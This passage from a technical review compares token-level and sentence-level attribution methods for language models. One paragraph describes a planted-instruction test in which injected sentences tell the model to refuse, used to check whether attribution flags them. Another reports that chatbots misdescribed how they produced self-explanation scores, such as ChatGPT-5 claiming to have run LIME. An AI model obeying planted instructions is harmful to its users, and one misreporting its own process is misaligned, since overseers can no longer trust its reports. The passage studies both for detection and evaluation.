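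With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat every other method in the comparison, including leave-one-out, attention and gradient norms. More removals, up to 256, could improve it further. Average attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. In a smaller test, ContextCite also did best on Llama-3-70B. It identified more influential sentences than KernelSHAP did, especially with few removals. KernelSHAP's regression gives most weight to copies with nearly all or nearly none of the sentences.

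The comparison scored the same sentences in two ways, by summing attention or gradient scores over their tokens and by removing sentences. Removal did better, but summing may not be the reason. Both evaluation measures are based on the effect of removing sentences, which is what ContextCite estimates. AT2 also sums attention over tokens, and it performed about as well as regression after learning which heads to use, so the choice of token scores probably mattered more than summing them.

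Cohen-Wang and colleagues also ran ContextCite on single words, using the reading-comprehension dataset DROP. It still matched or beat the other methods, but its linear datamodeling score was lower than for sentences. They suggest that a statement may depend on many individual words, which would make the scores less sparse, and that words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do. Either would make a sparse linear model less suitable. But the word-level test used a different dataset, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of scoring words instead of sentences.

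A test with planted instructions depends less on removal. The researchers inserted sentences that told the model to do something else, such as refuse the request, and checked whether ContextCite ranked the planted text first. It did so in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. On Phi-3-mini, it did so for 90% of 20 handwritten instructions and 85% of 22 that an algorithm had optimised. The paper's summary reports more than 95% for both kinds of attack, which the detailed results for Phi-3-mini don't support.

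One of ContextCite's apparent errors may have been correct. Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester's death instead of the planted text. The model also refused when the planted text was absent.

### Facts that several sentences repeat

Random removal handles repetition better than leave-one-out, but the score it gives each repeated sentence shrinks as the number of repeats grows. Suppose $m$ sentences all state that Ana lives in Lima, and the model needs just one of them. A given sentence matters only in copies that lack the other $m-1$, which happens with probability $1/2^{m-1}$. If losing all $m$ sentences lowers the log-probability by 3.0, a regression on log-probabilities gives each sentence a score of $3.0/2^{m-1}$ before any penalty.

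With two such sentences, each scores 1.5, the same as its Shapley value. With five, each scores 0.19, while its Shapley value is 0.60. The five regression scores sum to 0.94, less than a third of the true joint effect. The penalty would shrink them further and might set some to zero.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear model to fail in such cases. They suggest setting aside a few removals when fitting it, then testing whether the scores predict the results of those removals. This checks the particular explanation a user wants to rely on, and requires a few more runs of the language model.

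### Influence that passes through earlier output

The output also consists of segments, and ContextCite explains each statement given the preceding part of the response. It can therefore miss context that a statement depends on through an earlier statement. Suppose the context gives a man's year of birth, and the model answers "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Removing the birth year from the context may hardly change the probability of the age, because the answer already contains the year.

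Many methods that add up scores over output tokens have the same problem. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, criticise them for treating every output token as equally important and ignoring how earlier output influences later output. Their own method, CAGE, scores the earlier output as well as the prompt. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the direct influences on each output unit so that they sum to 1. If the matrix $A$ holds these direct influences, the total influence along all paths is

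$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Suppose the statement about the man's age draws 0.8 of its influence from the statement about his birth and 0.2 from the question. The statement about his birth draws 0.9 from the context sentence and 0.1 from the question. The context sentence then gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the question gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. Counting only direct influence, the context sentence would have scored zero.

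Walker and Ewetz report that CAGE improved explanations by up to 40% on average. But its scores no longer correspond to a measured change in the output. Like other scores with a fixed total, they can make irrelevant text look important, and text that made the answer less likely cannot get a negative score.

### Groups that match the interactions

You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, offer a theoretical argument for scoring groups. They study neural networks built to explain themselves, whose prediction is a sum of contributions from groups of input features. To measure how well such contributions describe a target function $f$, they keep a subset $S$ of the features, set the others to zero, and calculate the insertion error:

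$$\text{InsErr}(S) = \Big|\, f(x_S) - f(0) - \sum_{G_i \subseteq S} \alpha_i \,\Big|$$

The contribution $\alpha_i$ of group $G_i$ counts only if $S$ contains the whole group. The total insertion error sums the insertion error over all possible subsets $S$.

Take a context of three sentences. The second names Ana's employer, the first says where that company is based and the third says what it ships. A question asks for both facts about her employer, and each correct part adds 1 to the target score. The name of the employer is necessary for both parts:

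$$f = x_1 x_2 + x_2 x_3$$

If each sentence has its own score, the lowest possible total error is 2. Giving 1 to the second sentence and 0 to the others achieves this, with an error of 1 when only the second sentence is present and 1 when all three are. Giving the overlapping groups {1, 2} and {2, 3} a score of 1 each produces no error.

You et al. prove a lower bound on the error of any set of individual feature scores for larger versions of this function, in which each product contains many features and the two products share some of them. They computed the bound for up to 20 features, and their fitted curve rises by about 22% per added feature. For a similar deletion error on a single long product, the total nearly doubles with each added feature. They conjecture that both exponential trends continue but have not proved it.

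The growth in total error overstates the problem, because the number of subsets also doubles with each added feature. At 20 features, the fitted deletion curve gives a total error of about 185,000 over roughly a million subsets, which is an average of about 0.18 per subset when the full effect is 1.

Insertion error can be low even for a useless explanation. You et al. show that, for a single product of any length, scoring every feature zero gives a total insertion error of at most 1. The target is zero for every subset except the complete input, so the all-zero explanation is wrong only on the complete input, which is the one being explained.

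They also prove that groups can bring both errors to zero. If the target function is a sum of $m$ terms that each depend on a different group of features, $m$ groups are enough. But any function of $d$ present or missing features is such a sum with up to $2^d - 1$ groups, so the result is useful only if a small number of groups describes the model well and someone can find them.

Cutting text into sentences or paragraphs doesn't guarantee such groups. In the example about Ana's employer, the groups overlap, while ordinary segments do not. Merging the first two sentences, the last two, or all three still leaves a total error of at least 2. Larger segments therefore do no better here than single sentences, because no possible cut matches how the facts combine.

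You et al.'s system learns its groups from data. For each input, it selects up to 20 possibly overlapping groups, each containing 20% of the features. An existing model makes a prediction from each group alone, and the system adds these predictions using learned weights.

The new system had an error rate of 36.6% on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, compared with 31.8% for the original BERT model. Its groups overlapped with human-marked evidence about as much as LIME's selections did. The weighted sum exactly accounts for the new system's prediction, but the new system doesn't always give the same answer as the original model. Someone who wants to know why an existing chatbot said "Lima" would still need a way to explain that chatbot.

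### Impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves limits for methods that are both complete and linear. A complete method gives scores that sum to the difference between the model's output and its output on a baseline. A linear method, in the paper's sense, scores each feature by its own contribution when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties, but LIME and plain gradients do not.

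The proof uses the fact that a complete score depends on the baseline, which may be far from the input. Suppose two models each take a single feature, which is 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline. Both models output 0 at the input and at the baseline, but as the feature increases past 1, model A's output rises and model B's falls. A complete method must give the feature a score of 0 in both cases, so we can't tell from the score whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the output.

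Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any two behaviours near the input, provided the class of models is flexible enough. If a rule that uses the scores to tell the two behaviours apart is guaranteed to detect one at least 80% of the time, its guaranteed detection rate for the other is at most 20%, which is no better than random guessing.

This is a worst-case result, and a particular trained model may be easier to explain. But in experiments with small networks on five tabular and three image datasets, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing on almost every task. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. None of the experiments used language models.

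The same limit applies to segment scores that are sums of integrated gradients. Summing token scores adds no information, so if the token scores can't distinguish two behaviours, their sums can't either. Bilodeau and colleagues also extend their theorem to groups of features that change together.

The theorem does not apply to removing whole segments. It assumes that a feature can take a range of values around its current one, but a segment in a removal experiment is either present or missing. Leave-one-out measures exactly how the target score changes when one segment alone is removed. The theorem also covers only complete methods, and neither leave-one-out nor ContextCite is complete.

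Shapley values for segments have a similar ambiguity, even though the theorem does not apply. Suppose two sentences each raise the log-probability by 1.5, whether or not the other is present. Each has a Shapley value of 1.5, as did each of the two sentences that both say Ana lives in Lima. Deleting one of the independent sentences lowers the log-probability by 1.5, while deleting one of the sentences about Ana doesn't lower it at all. We therefore can't predict the effect of a deletion from the Shapley values alone.

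A removal score also doesn't show what would happen if someone edited a sentence instead of deleting it. A sentence has many possible wordings, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect their results to hold for inputs with more than a few distinct values. They recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on the relevant inputs. This can take many runs if the question covers every small change to many features, such as about 20,000 for a reliable answer in their example with ten features. But to find out whether the model would answer "Quito" if the context said that Ana had moved to Quito, one can change the city's name and run the model once.

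## Whether segment scores are more stable

A segment score can be more stable than the token scores inside it because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Suppose the true scores of a sentence's 25 tokens sum to 1.0, and each measured score is off by about 0.1, independently of the others. The error of the sum is then about $0.1 \times \sqrt{25} = 0.5$, so the sentence's score is about twice its error. If all the tokens contribute equally, each has a true score of 0.04, or about 0.4 times its error, so scoring the whole sentence raises the ratio of score to error from 0.4 to 2. But if one token accounts for the whole 1.0, its score is about ten times its error, and adding the other 24 tokens lowers the ratio to 2.

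More generally, let $m$ of the $n$ tokens share a total influence $E$ equally, and let each token have an error of $\sigma$:

$$\text{ratio for one token} = \frac{E}{m\sigma}, \qquad \text{ratio for the segment} = \frac{E}{\sqrt{n}\,\sigma}$$

The segment has the better ratio only if $m$ is greater than $\sqrt{n}$. In a 25-token sentence, more than five tokens must matter. The answer "Lima" comes mostly from two words, so summing the scores across the sentence would add noise to a clear signal. Summing would help with the verdict on a film review, which may come from dozens of words.

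Errors that tokens share do not average out. If the errors of any two tokens have a correlation of $\rho$, the error of the sum is

$$\sigma\sqrt{n\,[1 + (n-1)\rho]}$$

With $\rho = 0.2$, the error for 25 tokens grows from 0.5 to 1.2, and the ratio falls from 2 to 0.83. With $\rho = 1$, the ratio is 0.4, the same as for a single token. Errors are positively correlated when, for example, a method overrates text near the start of a prompt and so overrates every token in the first sentence. Grouping works best when errors are negatively correlated, as when a method gives "Palm" most of the credit in one run and "Coast" most of it in the next. The total for "Palm Coast" may then hardly change.

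Removing whole segments can improve stability in another way, because there are fewer scores to estimate with the same number of model runs. For the prompt with 2,000 tokens in 80 sentences, 200,000 runs allow 100 random orders when estimating Shapley values for tokens, but 2,500 when estimating them for sentences. If single draws vary equally in both cases, the sampling error is a fifth as large for sentences. Leave-one-out doesn't benefit, because it has no sampling error.

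### Rerunning the explanation

Sampled Shapley values become less stable as texts get longer. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (2023), the rankings were already markedly less stable at 20 tokens, and the trend held across datasets. The paper's explanation is that a short phrase can change a classifier's prediction, and a long text has more such phrases than the samples can cover. This suggests that scoring fewer, larger units would improve stability, but the experiment varied text length, not unit size.

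In *More Than Words*, Zafar and colleagues tested whether sentence scores are more stable than token scores. They trained BERT and three related classifiers on film reviews (IMDB), medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles (labelled promotional or neutral). For each input, they ran SHAP ten times and compared the top 25% of tokens or sentences between runs. They scored sentences in two ways, by removing whole sentences and by summing token scores. The table shows the change in median Jaccard similarity from token scores to sentence scores, in percentage points. Each range covers the four classifiers.

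| | IMDB | Medical | Wikipedia |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average number of sentences | 10 | 8 | 117 |
| SHAP rerun, whole sentences removed | +62 to +67 | +25 to +65 | +12 to +36 |
| SHAP rerun, token scores summed | −5 to 0 | −2 to +13 | −17 to +8 |
| New training seed, whole sentences removed | +5 to +22 | +9 to +17 | −25 to −4 |

Removing whole sentences made reruns more similar in all twelve combinations of classifier and dataset, but summing token scores made them less similar in eight. The gain therefore came mainly from estimating fewer scores, not from token errors cancelling out.

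The number of samples explains much of the difference. SHAP drew 2,048 samples plus two for each unit. A review with ten sentences has only 1,024 subsets of sentences, fewer than the roughly 2,070 samples, so its sentence scores should be close to the exact Shapley values. The same review has about 230 words, and the roughly 2,500 samples drawn for them cover almost none of the possible subsets of words. A Wikipedia article with 117 sentences also has far more subsets than samples, and the gain was mostly smaller there.

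The measure somewhat exaggerates the gain. With eight sentences, the top 25% is two sentences, so the similarity of two runs can only be 0%, 33% or 100%. If the runs pick the same two sentences in even slightly more than half of the comparisons, the median is 100%. Chance contributes less to the gain, since random choices would give a similarity of about 18% for eight sentences and 14% for a long list of tokens.

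Stable scores also did not show that the classifier had learned anything. When Zafar and colleagues reset its top layers to random values, scores from removing whole sentences were still 19 to 66 points more similar across reruns than token scores.

### Retraining the model

Sentence scores were more stable than token scores across training seeds on some datasets but not others. On film reviews and medical abstracts, two classifiers trained from different seeds produced more similar heatmaps when sentences were removed than when tokens were. For BERT on film reviews, the top sentences were identical in 53% of cases, while the top tokens never were. On Wikipedia articles, removing sentences gave less similar heatmaps than removing tokens for all four classifiers. A long article may contain many sentences that support the same label, so two classifiers can agree on the label while relying on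 different sentences.

Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020), in *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, suggest that removing whole sentences gives steadier results across models because it leaves more natural text than removing words. They compared BERT's vectors for 10,000 Wikipedia passages before and after a removal. The distance between the two sets of vectors was 4.1 after removing one sentence and 8.6 after removing the same number of words at random. Two classifiers that agree on ordinary text may disagree more on broken text. But the reversal on long articles shows that natural text alone is not enough to make heatmaps similar.

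Zafar and colleagues also compared a trained classifier with its reset copy. A good method should find little overlap between the two, and removing whole sentences lowered the overlap in 10 of 12 combinations. The greater similarity between trained classifiers on film reviews and medical abstracts therefore probably reflects something they both learned.

Integrated gradients failed this check. Summing their token scores by sentence usually made the heatmaps of two trained classifiers more similar, but in 10 of 12 combinations it also increased the overlap with the reset copy. For DistilBERT on medical abstracts, overlap rose by 23 points between trained classifiers and by 39 points between the trained classifier and its reset copy. Length bias may partly explain this, since it can rank the same long sentences highest in two unrelated heatmaps.

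### Paraphrases and moved boundaries

There appears to be no published test that paraphrases an input and compares how stable one method's scores are for tokens, sentences and paragraphs. The closest is in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, where paraphrasing reduced accuracy more for whole conversation turns than for shorter spans. But that test measured accuracy against labels and did not score single tokens.

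A proper test would need to match each unit in the original text with one in the paraphrase. If "moved to Lima" becomes "settled in Lima", the word "moved" has no exact counterpart, but the sentence does. Sentence scores are therefore easier to compare across paraphrases, whether or not they are more stable.

There also appears to be no published test of how much scores change when segment boundaries move. Rychener and colleagues do not study how to divide a text. With leave-one-out, the effect can be large. One sentence in the earlier example mentions Lima twice. If a writer splits it into two sentences, the evidence disappears from the sentence map, although the meaning is the same.

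Segment boundaries can change a ranking even when each segment's score is the sum of its parts' scores. If one paragraph scores 3 and another scores 2, splitting the first into halves that score 1.5 each moves the second to the top. Users can check for this by dividing the text in two or three reasonable ways and running the attribution method on each.

### Agreement between methods on phrases

Some disagreement between attribution methods arises because they choose different words in the same phrase. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) studied this in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, using DistilBERT on e-SNLI. For each pair of sentences in this dataset, the model must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They trained the model from ten random seeds and kept the version whose attributions varied least.

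They applied six methods to 9,842 test pairs: LIME, the SHAP variant Partition SHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, and integrated gradients with and without multiplication by the input. They first took the four highest-scoring tokens from each heatmap, because human annotators had marked an average of four words per pair.

The methods tended to select different kinds of words. For gradient times input and both versions of integrated gradients, about one in ten selected tokens was punctuation. The word classes these three methods selected usually differed significantly from those selected by the other three methods and by people, but Kamp and colleagues found no significant differences within each group. Punctuation is unlikely to help with the task, since most sentences end in a full stop whatever the correct answer, but it may indicate that a nearby word matters.

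In phrases such as "the ships", the plain gradient almost always chose the noun. Gradient times input chose "the" in 899 of the 1,951 phrases where the plain gradient had chosen the noun. In those 899 cases, the two methods would disagree on the token even though they point to the same phrase.

Kamp and colleagues therefore used a parser to divide the text into short phrases, with punctuation marks as separate units. This reduced an average of 24.4 tokens to 15.3 spans. They counted a span as selected if a method had selected any token in it, and did not compute new attribution scores. Under this rule, two methods agree if one selects "the" and the other selects "ships" in the same span. Whether this should count as agreement depends on the task. In "not good", for example, marking "not" gives a reader different information from marking "good".

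Agreement also rises simply because there are fewer units to choose from. If two methods each pick four tokens at random from 24, they share 4/24, or 17%, of their picks on average. With 15 spans, they share 4/15, or 27%. If the text had only five paragraphs, two random choices of four would share 80%. A fair comparison therefore has to subtract chance:

$$\text{corrected agreement} = \frac{A - A_{\text{chance}}}{1 - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

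A value of 0 means that the methods agree no more than random choices would, and 1 means that they agree completely.

To calculate $A$, Kamp and colleagues give each unit 1 if both methods selected it and 0.5 if only one did, then average over the units that at least one method selected. $A$ is therefore 0.5 when the selections don't overlap. For the main comparison, they replaced the fixed choice of four tokens with a dynamic cut-off, which selects every token that scores higher than both its neighbours and higher than the average for the text.

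Agreement averaged 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for spans. Kamp and colleagues compared these values with random selections that matched a fixed choice of four tokens, and agreement exceeded chance by more for spans than for tokens. But the dynamic cut-off selected more than four tokens, up to 7.3 on average for one method, which makes accidental agreement more likely.

Kamp and colleagues also computed a better baseline by shuffling each method's scores within the text, applying the same dynamic cut-off and comparing the result with the original selection. The table uses the average of these baselines over the six methods, and the corrected values come from the formula above.

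| | Tokens | Spans |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average agreement between methods | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Chance, based on four tokens | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Chance, based on shuffled scores | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Corrected agreement, based on four tokens | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Corrected agreement, based on shuffled scores | 0.08 | 0.09 |

With the better baseline, spans no longer have an advantage. A difference of 0.01 is too small to interpret because rounding in the published figures could produce it.

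The same problem affects the comparison between fixed and dynamic cut-offs. The dynamic cut-off raised span agreement most between gradient times input and integrated gradients, by 0.07. But with it, these methods selected 6.5 and 6.9 spans instead of 3.6 and 3.7. The same increase in the number of randomly selected spans would also raise agreement by about 0.07, from 0.57 to 0.64.

Kamp and colleagues recommend a stricter cut-off, the average of only the positive scores. It selects between 3.3 and 4.6 tokens, and no method falls below its own chance level. With this cut-off, LIME and Partition SHAP, the two methods that agreed most, reached 0.81 on tokens and 0.83 on spans, or about 0.58 for both after correction for chance. Gradient times input's corrected agreement with its closest partner rose slightly, from about 0.07 on tokens to 0.12 on spans. Grouping words into phrases may therefore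 resolve a few disagreements over articles and nouns, but this experiment gives little reason to expect much more.

### Disagreement between sentence maps

Even when attribution methods score whole sentences, they can choose very different ones. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei et al., 2026) compares several methods with its own explainer, which was trained for chatbots that return only text.

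Their explainer consists of two neural networks. The first learns to score how well a prompt and a response belong together. This score, called the energy, should be low for a real prompt with the chatbot's own response and high for a mismatched pair. Some mismatched pairs combine a prompt with a response written by a person or another model. Others combine part of one prompt with part of the response to a different prompt, so the network has to learn which sentences go together instead of relying on writing style alone.

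The second network selects the prompt sentences that matter for a chosen sentence of the response. It is trained so that its selection has low energy with that response sentence and the remaining prompt sentences have high energy, with a penalty for selecting too many. After training, the explainer needs no further runs of the chatbot and draws no random samples, so rerunning it on the same text gives the same scores. But it has learned which sentences tend to occur together, and Rezaee and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a causal measurement.

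The comparison used WikiBio, where each prompt lists facts about a person as separate sentences and a language model turns them into a biography. It measured how often one method's top-scoring sentence was among another method's top two. For methods that score tokens, each sentence's score was the sum of its tokens' scores.

GradientSHAP averages gradients between a baseline and the input. Its top sentence matched gradient times input in only 28% of cases. Attention rollout matched sentence-level leave-one-out in 12%. The study's prompts averaged about 15 sentences, so a random choice would match about 2/15 (13%) of the time if no scores were tied. By this measure, attention rollout and leave-one-out agreed no more often than chance.

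Methods that work in similar ways agreed much more often. LIME and leave-one-out both remove sentences and measure the change in log-probability. LIME's top sentence matched leave-one-out in 76% of cases, and leave-one-out's top sentence matched LIME in 63%. The top sentence from average attention matched attention rollout in 91% of cases. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from differences in what the methods measure, and using larger units doesn't remove those differences.

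One result calls for caution about the exact percentages. Rezaee and colleagues' simple baseline selected the prompt sentence whose wording was closest to the response. Its top choice matched every attention, gradient and removal method in 100% of cases, although those methods often did not match one another. Ties might explain part of this result, because the test accepts every sentence tied for either of the two highest scores.

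The study shows that much disagreement remains between sentence maps, but it did not compare the same methods on tokens, so it cannot show whether using sentences reduced or increased the disagreement.

### Comparing a map with a coarser version of itself

Stability can also mean that scores for small and large units agree. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, tested this on a database task in which a model reads two records, such as two descriptions of a camera, and decides whether they refer to the same thing. The small units are words, and the large units are whole fields, such as the product's name or price.

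Teofili and colleagues asked Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B to score the words and the fields that had led to their decisions. They ranked the fields by their average word scores and compared this ranking with the one from the field scores. Across ten datasets, Kendall's τ between the two rankings was often close to zero. The top-ranked field could therefore depend on whether a model scored words or fields.

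The models wrote these scores as text about themselves rather than computing them with an attribution method. When Teofili and colleagues asked the models how they had produced the scores, ChatGPT-5 usually replied that it had run LIME, but sometimes that the numbers were placeholders. Llama described different procedures for different records. Claude described a rule of thumb inspired by LIME and said it had not run the full algorithm.

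Changing the style of the prompt also changed the scores. Rankings of fields from different prompts often had a τ between 0 and 0.5 for Llama and Claude, and about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. Teofili and colleagues report very similar results for words, so larger units did not make these explanations noticeably more stable.

CERTA, an attribution method that tests the model's behaviour, was only slightly more consistent. It copies values from other records into the input until the model's decision flips, and scores each unit by how often changing it was necessary for the flip. The average τ between its word and field rankings was 0.15 for ChatGPT-5, 0.21 for Llama and 0.35 for Claude. CERTA still did well at both levels when Teofili and colleagues removed the highest-scored units and measured how much the model's accuracy fell.

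A low correlation between word-level and field-level scores does not prove that either map is wrong. Averaging word scores can alone change how the fields rank, because it dilutes a single important word in a long field. Changing a whole field can also reveal interactions that changing one word at a time misses. Summed integrated gradients are consistent across levels by construction, so their agreement is not evidence that the scores are right at either level.

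## Whether segment scores are more faithful

Methods that score sentences or phrases often do well on removal tests. But most published comparisons change the attribution method along with the size of the units, so a good result does not show that larger units made the scores more faithful.

### Sentences and phrases against automatic spans

Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran removal tests on MExGen, their framework that scores sentences first and then splits the top-scoring ones into phrases or words. They explained models' summaries of news articles from the XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail datasets, and models' answers to questions about Wikipedia paragraphs from SQuAD. The models ranged from DistilBART (306 million parameters) to Flan-UL2 (20 billion). Each test used 500 or 1,000 examples.

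MExGen chooses the units, and a removal method then computes their scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried leave-one-out, C-LIME and L-SHAP. C-LIME fits a surrogate regression and removes at most two or three units at a time, whereas ordinary LIME can remove any number. L-SHAP estimates Shapley values by removing a unit together with a few of its neighbours.

Flan-UL2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct ran behind an interface that returned only text, so the target score had to be a similarity between the new answer and the original. The choice of similarity measure affects the map. For DistilBART on XSUM, where log-probabilities were also available, Monteiro Paes and colleagues computed C-LIME maps with log-probability and with five text-based scores, then correlated the rankings. The two most similar maps had a correlation of 0.95, and both used the probability a second model assigns to the original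 summary given the new one.

The map based on log-probability was much less like the others, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.58. For Flan-T5-Large on SQuAD, using L-SHAP, the correlations were between 0.44 and 0.47. Changing the target score can therefore considerably reorder the same units, so a comparison of words and sentences has to use the same target score for both.

The main alternative to MExGen in the removal tests was PartitionSHAP, which estimates Shapley values and had at least as many model runs. The table gives the area under the removal curve over the first 20% of tokens, as published in 2025. Higher is better, but only areas in the same row are comparable, because the target score was log-probability for DistilBART and Flan-T5-Large and text similarity for the other models.

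| Dataset and model | PartitionSHAP | Leave-one-out | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| XSUM, DistilBART | 9.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 13.6 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 17.2 |
| XSUM, Llama-3-8B | 20.2 | 22.1 | 22.2 | 22.4 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DistilBART | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Flan-UL2 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Llama-3-8B | 22.1 | 26.1 | 26.3 | 26.4 |
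| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 58.8 | 60.2 | 61.1 | 62.7 |
| SQuAD, Llama-3-8B | 38.5 | 54.9 | 57.0 | 56.4 |

Dividing an area by 20 gives the average height of the curve. In the first row, the log-probability per output token fell by an average of 0.68 with C-LIME and 0.47 with PartitionSHAP. MExGen's methods had larger areas in seven of the eight rows. The exception was Flan-UL2 on CNN/Daily Mail, where they were still ahead for the first 5% of tokens. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that PartitionSHAP may do better when more text is removed because it removes larger sets of tokens when computing its scores.

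The same reasoning may explain some of MExGen's wins. C-LIME learns from copies of the text with only a few units missing, and a test that stops after removing 20% of the text also leaves most of it in place. Removing more text might change the ranking of the methods.

These results do not show that segments are more faithful than tokens, because PartitionSHAP also scores segments. It divides the text into spans and gives every token in a span the same score. MExGen and PartitionSHAP differ in where they place the boundaries and how they compute scores, and MExGen also refines some of its units.

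Two further tests kept the units the same. Monteiro Paes and colleagues gave Captum's version of LIME the same units and number of runs as C-LIME, and C-LIME was clearly better on DistilBART with XSUM, the only setting tested. They also asked two language models to rank the units that had mattered most for their own summaries. On XSUM, with log-probability as the target score, Granite-3.3-8B's ranking reached an area of 9.5, compared with 18.9 for C-LIME. The gap was much smaller for DeepSeek-V3 on CNN/Daily Mail with a text-based target score, where the model's ranking reached 13.5 and C-LIME 14.1. The scoring method can therefore double the area even when the units stay the same size.

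### Words against sentences with the same method

An appendix of *Tokengeist* comes closer to a controlled comparison. The system traces an AI agent's claim to the earlier conversation turns it draws on, then repeats the process for those turns. The appendix tests the system scoring words and scoring sentences, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and three attribution methods. The test data are ten conversations from each of two benchmarks, ConFETTI (62 claims) and TauBench (60 claims).

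The researchers compared the traced links with a reference graph for each claim. They report an F1 score for the links and the share of original sources that the trace recovered. The better unit depended on the method:

- With average attention, sentences raised F1 by 0.16 on ConFETTI and 0.13 on TauBench. They also raised the share of sources recovered on ConFETTI by 0.13.
- With AT2, which learns how much weight to give each attention head, sentences raised F1 by 0.11 and the share of sources by 0.15 on ConFETTI. On TauBench, the advantage was smaller and the results were mixed.
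- With AttnTrace, which combines attention scores from many random subsets of the context, words did better. On TauBench, they raised F1 by 0.07 and the share of sources by 0.28.

*Tokengeist* attributes the first two results to attention's tendency to concentrate on punctuation and other uninformative tokens. A turn's score is the highest score of any unit in it, so one such token can decide which turn scores highest when the units are words. Suppose a full stop in an irrelevant turn receives 0.05 of the attention, and the nine other tokens in its sentence receive 0.001 each. A relevant turn has a sentence of 20 tokens that receive 0.01 each. The irrelevant turn scores higher when the units are words (0.05 against 0.01), but the relevant turn scores higher when they are sentences, because its tokens add up to 0.20 against 0.059.

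The paper describes this as averaging out the spikes, but its formula for average attention adds up the tokens' scores. Longer sentences tend to get higher sums, so some of the gain could come from length if the relevant turns in these conversations tend to contain longer sentences.

AttnTrace explains the word version's advantage by its smaller units, which give finer control over which text each random subset contains. But the number of subsets grows with the number of units, so the word version also had far more model runs. More runs reduce sampling error, which could explain some or all of the advantage.

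The samples are also small. If the 60 or so claims were independent and each trace were either right or wrong, two equally good versions would typically differ by up to about 0.09 by chance. The difference of 0.28 is much larger than that, but the differences of 0.07 and 0.11 are close to it. The true uncertainty could be smaller, because both versions traced the same claims, or larger, because several claims came from each conversation.

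A more basic limitation is that the test does not measure faithfulness directly. Language models created the reference graphs, and people checked samples of them. The graphs record where the information in a claim appears to come from, which may differ from what influenced the model. On TauBench, GPT-4.1 wrote the agent's turns, but the attention scores came from Llama. A correct trace there shows that Llama's attention can locate the source of a claim, but does not show that GPT-4.1 relied on that source.

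Sentences also did better than words in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' removal tests of ContextCite, which measure faithfulness more directly, but on different datasets. Together, the two studies suggest that using sentences helps when token scores have large isolated errors, as raw attention scores do, but they do not show that larger units are better in general.

### Following influence through written reasoning

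Sentences are a common unit for explaining models that reason in writing before they answer. For example, Walker and Ewetz's method, CAGE, traces influence from the prompt through earlier output sentences to the answer. They added it to five attribution methods and compared each with its ordinary version, which counts only the prompt's direct influence. They tested two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 on maths problems, questions that required several facts, and requests to repeat some of the facts in a list.

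In the removal test, CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, which covered five methods, four models, three datasets and two related measures. The improvement averaged 16% on the maths problems and 11% on the other tasks. Some differences were tiny, such as a fall in the area from 0.185 to 0.184 (lower is better).

The 40% average improvement that Walker and Ewetz report comes from another test, attribution coverage. They inserted irrelevant sentences into maths problems and treated all the original sentences as relevant. With $k$ relevant sentences, an even division would give each $1/k$ of the total score. Coverage is the fraction of relevant sentences whose share is between 0.5 and 1.5 times that amount.

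A map can score perfectly on this measure without distinguishing relevant from irrelevant text. If a problem has three relevant sentences and two irrelevant ones, and a map gives all five the same score, each receives 0.20 of the total. That is within the accepted range of 0.17 to 0.50, so the map has perfect coverage. Coverage also assumes that the model relied about equally on every original sentence. The removal test is therefore better evidence for CAGE, and it shows a smaller gain.

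Both versions of each method scored sentences, so the gain comes from following indirect influence. But the experiment also includes two ways of computing a sentence's score. For integrated gradients, Walker and Ewetz averaged the token scores in each sentence. For the simplest removal method, they replaced whole sentences and measured the fall in log-probability. Without CAGE, on the simpler of the two measures, replacing whole sentences did better than integrated gradients in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

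This result is expected if averaging dilutes evidence or misses interactions. But the removal test replaced sentences with end-of-text tokens, as the removal method did, so it favoured that method. The two methods also differ in much more than how they arrive at a score for a sentence.

### Rewriting a sentence instead of deleting it

Deleting a step from a chain of reasoning leaves a text that the model would probably not have written. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoid this by having the model continue 100 times from the point just before a sentence. Each time, the model writes its own alternative to the sentence and finishes the reasoning. They compare the final answers with those from 100 continuations that keep the original sentence.

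Many of the alternatives say much the same thing as the original, which would hide its influence. Bogdan and colleagues therefore keep only the alternatives that are sufficiently different in meaning, according to a model that converts sentences into vectors. The importance of sentence $S_i$ is

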